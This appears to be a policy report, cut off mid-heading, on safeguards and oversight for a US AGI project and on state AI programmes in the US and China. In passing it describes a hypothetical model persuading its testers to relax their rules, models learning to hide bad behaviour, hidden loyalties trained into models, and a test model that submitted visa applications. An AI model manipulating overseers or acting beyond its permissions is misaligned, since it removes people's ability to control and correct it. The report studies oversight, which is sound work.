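Her first safeguard is a set of reporting rules. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown by a set factor. When she wrote, that factor was 2 in OpenAI's own policy, 4 in Anthropic's and 6 in Google DeepMind's. A 64-fold increase would trigger six reports under OpenAI's factor, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. Teams would have to report a capability well before it was dangerous enough to stop work, which leaves a safety margin. Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to a panel outside their chain of command, as employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. A surrogate could argue for them to keep them anonymous.

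The second safeguard is the power to pause. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. Work would also stop at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely.

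A civilian board of technical experts would judge the safety cases. She models it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The existing board can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, but Congress would give her board the legal power to forbid a training run. Passing a checkpoint would require a supermajority.

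The fourth safeguard divides checking between two teams. Auditors would examine whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked, while a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the estimators from the managers because people who have to decide whether a risk is worth taking may distort their estimate of it. She also wants an estimate of the total risk, which can be much larger than the risk accepted at any one checkpoint. If the board accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe at each of four checkpoints for each of ten models, the chance of at least one catastrophe across those 40 decisions would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9 per cent.

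The fifth safeguard is a geopolitics division that would track China's progress and plan for crises such as a threat of war or the theft of the model's weights. It would be separate from the teams building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. If the project paused because of a serious danger, the division's plan would be to tell China, offer evidence and seek a treaty.

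Such a treaty would need inspection methods that do not exist yet. Inspectors can measure enrichment at a uranium plant, but no physical trace distinguishes permitted computations from forbidden ones. Her sixth safeguard is therefore a research project on verification, probably at one of the Energy Department's laboratories. One idea is a chip that blocks computations banned by an agreement, and its proponents thought they could build convincing prototypes in about 18 months.

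The last safeguard limits the use of AI in the project's own research. The board would approve red lines on how much authority AI systems could have and a ceiling on how much they could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, a team that had spent 100 hours a week reviewing it would need at least 3,000 hours a week to keep up.

### One warning, from an engineer to Congress

Suppose an engineer testing a half-trained model finds that it can talk its testers into relaxing their own rules. The engineer asks the project's designated point of contact to stop the run, which the point of contact can do without anyone else's agreement. Senior employees take turns in this post and stay away from the model while on duty, so that it cannot persuade them too.

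Within about an hour, the engineer would send a written justification to the audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the justification would go to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse would also imitate CRITIC, an intelligence system that in its first year cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The president could order a halt but not a restart. Once the case had reached the board, only the board could overrule the engineer's stop, and it would need a supermajority to do so.

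Congress is not on her list of recipients. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could investigate, and the defence secretary would send the findings to Congress twice a year. A version without secret material would become public within 60 days. A warning could therefore take six months or more to reach Congress, which had created the board.

Under a deadline, the safeguards are probably weakest between the first hour and the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a safety case before training resumes, but she also wants staff to settle concerns at a lower level where they can. A manager facing a launch date could apply a quick fix, call the matter settled and restart training. Marshall's booster manager similarly decided in 1986 that the argument over Challenger's seals was closed at his level. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty fixes can teach a model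 to hide bad behaviour, so a quick fix might also make the next warning sign harder to find.

The point of contact is another weak spot. For security, the data centre would have no outside connection, so even the president's order to stop would have to go through this one person. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions a weaker arrangement, meant to prevent sabotage, in which staff could only request a pause and the audit or risk team would decide. Managers in a hurry would probably prefer this arrangement, but the engineer would again have to prove that a pause was needed.

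Leaders may also argue that stopping is the dangerous choice. In a scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), the leaders of the most advanced company insist that they must continue at full pace so their model can solve safety problems before a less careful rival catches up. A board could not easily dismiss that argument, because it might be true and the evidence about the rival would come from the government trying to win the race.

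### What secrecy does to the safeguards

Reporting rules work only if the tests are good, and secrecy limits who can criticise them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that told US agencies to develop a classified process for testing frontier models. Secrecy could stop a developer from training a model to pass the tests, but it also keeps outside researchers from finding gaps in them.

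The dissent channel would also work less well, because a surrogate could hardly hide who had complained if only six people worked on a model. The panel, the surrogate and the auditors would all need clearances, which the executive branch grants. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving board members the same access as contractors on the site, and Congress would have to write that into law to stop officials from refusing a critic a clearance. The inspector general's access is less secure, because the Inspector General Act lets the defence secretary block some investigations on national security grounds, although Congress must be told.

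The verification project would be the easiest to open to outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it outside the core project, with looser clearances, so that foreign researchers could help. Openness would be harder for the geopolitics division, because proving to China that a pause was justified could mean sharing evidence from its own country's most closely guarded model.

If the project were a waived special access programme, at most 12 members of Congress would receive the withheld details, and they could not consult an outside expert about them. Congress's own staff may not be able to help much either. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff could use three chat services but none of the more capable tools that carry out tasks on their own. The Senate has reasonable security grounds for this caution, but its staff have little practical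 experience of the systems they would oversee.

Some members of Congress want a specialised committee to oversee AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost a vote for the Senate Democratic leadership on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said where he stands. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A joint committee could gather expertise and demand papers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could do both, but it seldom wanted to slow the programme it oversaw.

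### Whistleblowers and classified work

An engineer whose warning went nowhere might go outside the project. The law that applied would depend on who employed the engineer and what the danger was:

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Dangers it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety | In force |
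| Defence act for 2013 | Government contractors' staff | The same | In force |
| California's SB 53 | AI developers' staff | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Staff and contractors of AI companies | "Substantial and specific" danger, including to national security | Pending |

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a "substantial and specific" danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree widely about AI. She would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, are more comfortable with the existing phrase, because courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The pending bill also requires only a reasonable belief. But no court has applied the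 phrase to a half-trained model that might never have harmed anyone, and the government's whistleblower office calls legal protection for using dissent channels "untested".

Secrecy narrows these protections further. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect someone who gives the press information that an executive order requires to be kept secret, though an employee can take it to an inspector general. For intelligence agencies, a separate 1998 law gave the inspector general 14 days to judge whether a complaint was credible and the head of the agency another seven to pass it to Congress. A training run could finish within those three weeks. Officials can also stop an engineer from working by suspending their security clearance. Congress has forbidden doing this in retaliation, but in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal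 employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would leave most of this unchanged because it mainly covers people at private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July over its cost and President Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

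### Leaders who turn the system to their own use

The project's leaders could also misuse a model that worked perfectly. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to gain power. They would not need the many conspirators that a traditional coup requires. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that soldiers and police can limit what a government does to its own people by refusing orders, and that automating their work would weaken this check.

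Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentrated power outside the scope of her paper, apart from asking the geopolitics division to plan for an attempted coup within the project. The plan might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but neither would help much if the president were behind the attempt. She also limits the board to technical safety so that it does not gain too much power itself, but a model that reliably obeyed one person might pass every test of whether people could control it.

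In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them, that developers could train secret loyalties into a model, and that a few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. They proposed strict rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several separate bodies. Congressional overseers with access to the same model as the president's staff, for example, could use it to search the project's records for abuses.

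Giving more bodies access conflicts with compartmentation. The three writers also wanted governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a single AGI project would rule out. Audits for secret loyalties fit more easily into Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, because the audit team would already be looking for deception. But the auditors would have to report to someone other than the leaders they were investigating, and nobody knows how reliably they could find a loyalty that a skilled developer had hidden.

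### Contractors and compensation

None of the seven safeguards specifies who would pay for an accident. AI companies working for the government would probably ask for the kind of indemnity that nuclear contractors received in 1957. That indemnity covered risks no insurer could price, but it left the contractors little financial reason to be careful.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent and proposes that private frontier developers be liable for AI catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and be required to buy insurance. The insurers would then have a reason to inspect them. This would be hard to apply to a secret project, because insurers could not judge the risk of work they could not see. Fines might suit a secret project better. In 1988 Congress allowed the Energy Department to fine contractors that break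 nuclear safety rules, even though the department indemnifies them. An AGI project could fine a company that hid a test result or ignored an order to halt.

Contractors also have some legal protection without an indemnity. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from claims over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had disclosed any danger that it knew of and the government did not. The last condition gives a company a reason to pass on its engineers' warnings, but victims cannot recover damages for a faulty design from a supplier that meets all three conditions.

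A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Secrecy would still hinder lawsuits over a classified system, so a compensation fund with independent, security-cleared assessors might work better than the courts. Congress would have to finance the fund while the project was running so that people harmed by it didn't wait as long as the Nevada downwinders did.

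### Capture, delay and repeal

The board could end up serving the project it was supposed to control. Few people understand catastrophic AI risks well enough to judge a safety case, and the project might already employ many of them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which familiarity with basic safety ideas strongly predicted how they perceived the risk. A president could therefore influence the board's decisions by choosing which kind of expert to appoint. A supporter of faster development could also complain that her criteria favour worried people.

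The voting rules would provide some protection. If the board had five members and a supermajority meant two-thirds, a restart would need four votes, so the president's party, limited to three seats, could not approve one alone. But Hastings-Woodhouse would allow a simple majority to change the tests and the reporting requirements. Those three members could therefore raise the threshold for reporting a capability so high that the next engineer's discovery would not have to be reported.

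People who expect a close race would find delay the strongest objection. If each of the four checkpoints took three weeks, checking two successive models would take 24 weeks, almost all of a six-month lead. If nobody could write an adequate safety case, the stop would have no fixed end, and a critic could fairly call the plan a moratorium. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this. She argues that an uncontrolled AGI would be dangerous whichever country built it, and her geopolitics and verification work is meant to persuade China to slow down as well. But verification may not be ready in time, so the board might have to choose between approving a model that hasn't been shown to be safe and risking that an unrestrained rival gets ahead.

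The project's leaders could also remove many of the safeguards without a public vote. President Biden's 2023 order made companies report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pause rules, dissent panels and limits on automated research would be just as easy to revoke if they existed only in the project's internal policies. NASA had a milder version of this problem after Columbia, since its head could still overrule the chief engineer and the head of safety.

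A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish, but a president might still dismiss its members, as Trump dismissed a Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner in June 2025. Congress could make funding for each large training run depend on the board's approval, so that the work would stop if the board had no members. It would need to pass this law before the project began. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might be able to start one under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies accept defence contracts, though lawyers dispute how far that power goes. Even Grassley's much simpler whistleblower bill had been awaiting passage for nearly 18 months by November 2026.

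## State-led AI programmes in the United States and China, 2025 to 2026

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced a single AGI project. The US government had a science programme that it compared with the Manhattan Project, a voluntary safety agreement with six technology companies, and a task force under the director of national intelligence. China had national AI plans, large state investment funds and a secretive effort to make advanced chips.

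### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, opens by describing America as in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It put the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, in charge. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the mission as following a series of orders promoting American AI and an action plan of nearly a hundred federal measures.

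The department's main task was to build the American Science and Security Platform. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a system connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. A team designing an enzyme, for example, could generate thousands of versions with an AI model, simulate the promising ones on a supercomputer, make a few in an automated laboratory and use the results to improve the model.

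The order required the platform to follow the rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, and the department to vet outside users. These restrictions have a sound purpose, because some of the data could help a weapons designer, but they also let officials decide which outside scientists can check the results. Genesis is still far more open than the secret Timberwind rocket programme, since the department publishes its awards and names the teams.

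Unlike a single AGI project, Genesis applies AI to science, merges no companies, and relies on private developers for much of its technology. Representatives of 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, attended its first official meeting in December 2025, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025). Companies have since promised the mission computing time and access to their models. They can still train and sell those models as they like, and the arrangement does not give the department the power to halt a training run.

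By October 2026, the Genesis Mission had selected 297 projects in its first year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 of the larger projects, which share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital copy of a fusion machine to help operate it. Fermilab will use AI to design microchips for space and other extreme environments, and the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory will develop a system that can run particle accelerators on its own.

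The Genesis Mission fits the definition of a crash programme only loosely. It has a rival, but its director, Darío Gil, calls it "a decade-long endeavor". Its goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), which would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. Success will be hard to establish because scientific productivity has no agreed unit. Papers and patents are easy to count, but AI tools can increase the number of both without producing more discoveries.

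### Who is paying for Genesis

About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by late November 2026, and companies had committed $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The combined total is less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2025 dollars. The companies' share includes computing time and model access, so its value depends on the prices the companies assign to them. Serving one more laboratory may cost a company much less than it charges its customers.

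The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that allowed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. Neither figure had become law when FedScoop interviewed Gil. A stopgap measure was funding the department at 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December, and members had less than two weeks after their return to agree on a final bill.

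This refusal is one of the clearest examples of ordinary oversight in the current programmes. Members of Congress could see what the office was for and how much it would cost, and they declined to pay that much. Most members of the wartime Congress had no such choice about the atomic bomb. Gil has responded by offering committees demonstrations and technical help, and says Genesis cannot reach its intended scale without "Congress making it their own". Such support would give the mission a secure budget, but could also turn Congress from an overseer into a partner, as happened with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

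Genesis may already be taking funding from other research. Zhang writes that Gil "pushed back on reports" that his office was diverting research money to the mission. Both he and his critics could be partly right. A physics group that adds AI to its grant proposal to win Genesis money might do much the same research as before, while a group that cannot use AI might lose its grant. When a stopgap measure keeps the department's total budget flat, extra money for Genesis has to come from within that total or from partners. Comparing what each research field received in 2025 and 2027 would help settle the question, provided the department did not just relabel old grants as part of the mission.

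### Electricity, federal land and environmental review

AI data centres can also burden people outside the programme. In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley researchers estimated that data centres had used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and might use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. Most of that demand is commercial, but Genesis adds to it. When a company donates computing time to Genesis, the electricity appears in the company's accounts instead of the mission's.

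Other customers can end up paying for power lines and substations built for a data centre. Suppose a utility spends $900 million on them and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after ten years, $600 million (ignoring interest) is still unpaid, and the utility will ask regulators to let it charge its other customers. A contract requiring the data centre's owner to pay the full amount, even if it leaves early, would prevent this. If such a contract makes the site too expensive for the owner, the site is not worth its full cost.

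The government is also offering land for private AI data centres and power plants. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites: Oak Ridge, Savannah River, Paducah and the Idaho National Laboratory. They have space, security and connections to the grid. All four also have contamination from earlier nuclear work, so the department will have to decide who pays if construction disturbs it or interferes with the clean-up. A lease could settle this by requiring a survey before building starts and a bond to cover damage.

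An executive order issued that same month directed agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, partly by exempting more of them from full environmental review. Reviews can take years, and a second study of a well-known industrial site may find little new. But neighbours and officials also learn from a review how much water a data centre will use and where its generators' exhaust will go. Without one, they may find out only after the centre is running, when changes cost more.

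### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

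The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
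- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings, although the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

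The four layers resemble the checks on American companies' financial accounts. Under a 2002 law, an independent committee of a listed company's board hires the outside auditor, a separate body inspects the auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish false accounts. Each auditor knows that a regulator may later examine what it approved. The accord has equivalents of the committee and the auditor but not of the regulator. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings could hire another auditor, and the accord does not require it to publish either report.

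The accord could still improve on what came before, because an auditor who finds a fault leaves a written report that a court or congressional committee might later obtain. Congress would also know that each company should have such a report, whereas senators in 1967 had not known of the Phillips review.

An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. In the debate over racing, the term means ASI, but the Department of Energy's October announcement applies it to tools for designing enzymes and finding geothermal energy. A foreign analyst who reads that America must "lead the World in Super Intelligence" could easily mistake the renaming for a bid for dominance.

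### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, a former head of the SEC who became director of national intelligence in August 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice-President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

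Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The White House announced the task force without publishing its powers or a budget. Outsiders know about its charter mainly from copies that the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. According to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, the charter covers threats to water, finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, and whether the law should require AI developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Politico also reported that several influential Republican senators had not known about the plan beforehand. A task force of officials who already have salaries and staff can start without asking Congress for money.

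The Force first met officially on 15 October and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so its findings are due around 12 February 2027. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

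Its leaders, already dealing with a case in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, warned all developers that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. But without a legal duty to report, a developer that stays silent has not clearly broken any rule. The government could refuse it contracts or look for a violation of another law, but the punishment would then depend on how much the company sells to the government and how officials regard it.

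Michael is to build the incident reporting system. A single channel would help, because a developer whose model escapes from a test currently has no obvious place to report it. But a defence official may want to classify reports that engineers at other companies need. NASA runs a reporting system for pilots that removes their names and publishes many of the accounts. The task force could copy it, leaving out only the details an attacker would need.

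The Force also has two aims that can conflict. Trump told it to keep America in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. But the same people must judge whether the leading models are too dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict. However, a body that includes the defence secretary and the vice-president can get other departments to act, which an independent panel of scientists often cannot.

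Some of the government's rules for AI developers were already private. A June 2026 order, explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave agencies until 1 August to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government. On 4 August officials met the large developers at the White House. That week Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about being left out. Officials may have good reasons to hide the exact tests, but secrecy about the duties themselves is harder to justify, because small companies need to know the rules to follow them.

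### Deadlines for auditors and boards

On 3 December members of the task force met the companies that had signed the accord, with SpaceX, xAI's owner, attending for xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on the first dates for carrying it out:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will introduce its controls |
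| 31 January 2027 | Each company has minimum standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |
| About 12 February 2027 | The task force reports to Trump and Wiles |

The dates make a vague promise easier to check, since reporters can ask each company in January who its auditor is, but their order could weaken the first review. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have one month before the board committee met, which is hardly enough time to learn how a frontier developer works. The minimum standards are due on the day of that meeting, so the committee might be judging the company against newly adopted standards. Its first review would then rest mostly on what managers said about themselves. The committee could address this by meeting in January to set the auditor's questions and again in the summer to hear the answers.

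At the meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be correct, but the reassurance came from the developers and a government that wants them to lead. Independent cryptographers could not confirm it without seeing the discoveries.

### What the midterm elections change

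Democrats in Congress criticised the Force as soon as Trump announced it. Representative Lori Trahan said it had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The elections of November 2026 decided which party will control each chamber when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who can act on such complaints because they decide what to investigate and can usually issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

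A new majority in one chamber could start an investigation or block a budget, but it could not create a safety board or make the accord compulsory on its own. Those changes require a law, which must also pass the other chamber and then get the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends, so supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have to reintroduce it.

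Companies may be easier to investigate than the task force. If a committee asks for the report that Clayton sends to the White House, Trump can claim that the Constitution protects advice to a president. An AI company cannot make that claim about its auditor's findings, although it can ask the committee to keep trade secrets confidential. The accord could therefore give Congress more to inspect than intended. Developers might respond by asking auditors to put less in writing, and a committee should also ask whether they have done so.

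### China's plans and state money

China's government is more open about its national goals for AI than about its projects. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies.

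The Chinese state also invests directly. The third round of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, had capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), and a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. These figures are announced capital rather than spending, and local governments, state banks and private firms invest as well. Comparing them with the $7.5 billion committed to Genesis would therefore mean little, especially since most American AI investment is private.

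Central planning lets officials pursue expensive goals for many years without answering to shareholders. It also encourages local officials to report success and copy whatever the central government favours. A city that builds a data centre because Beijing wants more of them may leave it half empty, and local taxpayers or a state bank then bear the loss.

### The secret chip project

Advanced AI depends on chips that China cannot yet make in the quantities it wants. The finest circuits are printed with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can do this. Export controls have always prevented ASML from selling them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of such a machine, and that people who knew the project called it China's Manhattan Project.

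The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. According to Reuters, the team had finished the prototype early in 2025. It could generate the light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, was coordinating a network of firms and state research institutes.

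This fits the definition of a crash programme better than Genesis does, because it has a rival that controls the supply, a target date, duplicated effort and strict secrecy. Managers also tend to start cutting tests when they face a gap like the one between 2028 and 2030. The likely harm is more limited than it was at Mayak, since a failed chip machine does not contaminate the countryside. It would mainly consist of wasted money, accidents to workers, and years of research that scientists cannot publish.

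Most of the evidence comes from people Reuters did not name. They may have exaggerated the project's progress to impress others or played it down to protect it. Outsiders can check some of their claims later, because a factory that makes large numbers of advanced chips will have customers, and laboratories can take the chips apart. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how reliable the machine is, how much it cost or how many of its parts came from abroad.

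### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

The case that Beijing is not racing for AGI rests mainly on its published priorities. The AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, not progress towards human-level ability. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping, China's leader, stressed practical applications. There is no public sign that the state has merged its leading developers or given one of them most of the country's scarce chips. Rendall and colleagues also saw no clear evidence of a Chinese bid for ASI.

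Other evidence could support the view that Beijing is racing to build AGI. At a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said openly that they are aiming for AGI, and the party has ways to direct both firms. The chip project would supply what an AGI programme needs most, but it is weak evidence of a plan to build AGI, because China would want its own chips even if it cared only about factories, phones and weapons.

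The first reading fits the public record better. But a government that secretly wanted to reach AGI first would probably still promote ordinary uses of AI, so the record cannot rule out the second reading. The clearest warning would be a sudden shift of chips and researchers from many companies to one restricted site. Foreign governments might see the building and notice that well-known scientists had stopped publishing, though neither sign would be proof.

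China's AI safety rules give only limited reassurance. Rules in force since August 2023 make companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for its output, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Political control is a large part of the rules' purpose, although they also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. They do not apply to research models that the public cannot use, so a secret AGI project could train its model without being subject to them. An official safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses people losing control of AI, but it is only guidance and gives inspectors no legal power to stop a training run.

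The two governments also have few places to compare their intentions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a G7 meeting at Évian, where executives of frontier developers joined the leaders, and the first session of a United Nations dialogue in Geneva for all 193 member states. China belongs to the United Nations but not the G7. Even if the Geneva discussions were frank, the most important facts would remain secret, including what military laboratories are training, how many advanced chips each government controls, and whether an official who saw a dangerous result could stop the work.

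## Military and classified AI in the United States, 2025 to 2026

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already uses commercial AI in military operations. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave a speech on them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the main memorandum he told every part of the department to become "AI-first" and described military AI as a race that would last for the foreseeable future.

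### The January 2026 strategy

In the Department of War (2026) memorandum, Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. Project leaders had to report progress monthly and give users a demonstration within six months. A classified annex contains further projects, so outsiders cannot know how far the strategy extends.

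Hegseth wrote, under the heading "Speed Wins", that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how well a system pursues the aims its developers intended and managers use to mean agreement among offices. He may have meant the managers' sense, because the previous sentence is about measuring how fast teams work. In either sense, he told staff to accept a risk for speed, and he did not limit how much.

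Several of his orders put this into practice:

- Managers must measure how quickly each project deploys AI and report the figures every month.
- The department must be able to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is a main criterion for choosing suppliers.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers", which include limits on data sharing, security approvals, contracting rules, and "test and evaluation and certification".
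- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

Hegseth argued for speed because commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's falls behind. He also argued that soldiers who use a system in the field find its faults within days, while a formal process takes years. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The argument is strong for some uses. If a model can find and repair weaknesses in military networks, every month of delay leaves them open to attack.

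It is weaker for systems that help choose targets, because an error in the field can kill people before anyone reports it. Hegseth applied the same rule to both kinds of system. He did not name the adversaries in the race, estimate how close they were, or say what would count as winning.

His timetable could leave too little time for testing. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every three months and the department fields each one 30 days later. Any test that takes more than a month will finish after soldiers have started using the model, and one that takes more than four months will finish after the next model has replaced it.

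### Cuts at the weapons testing office

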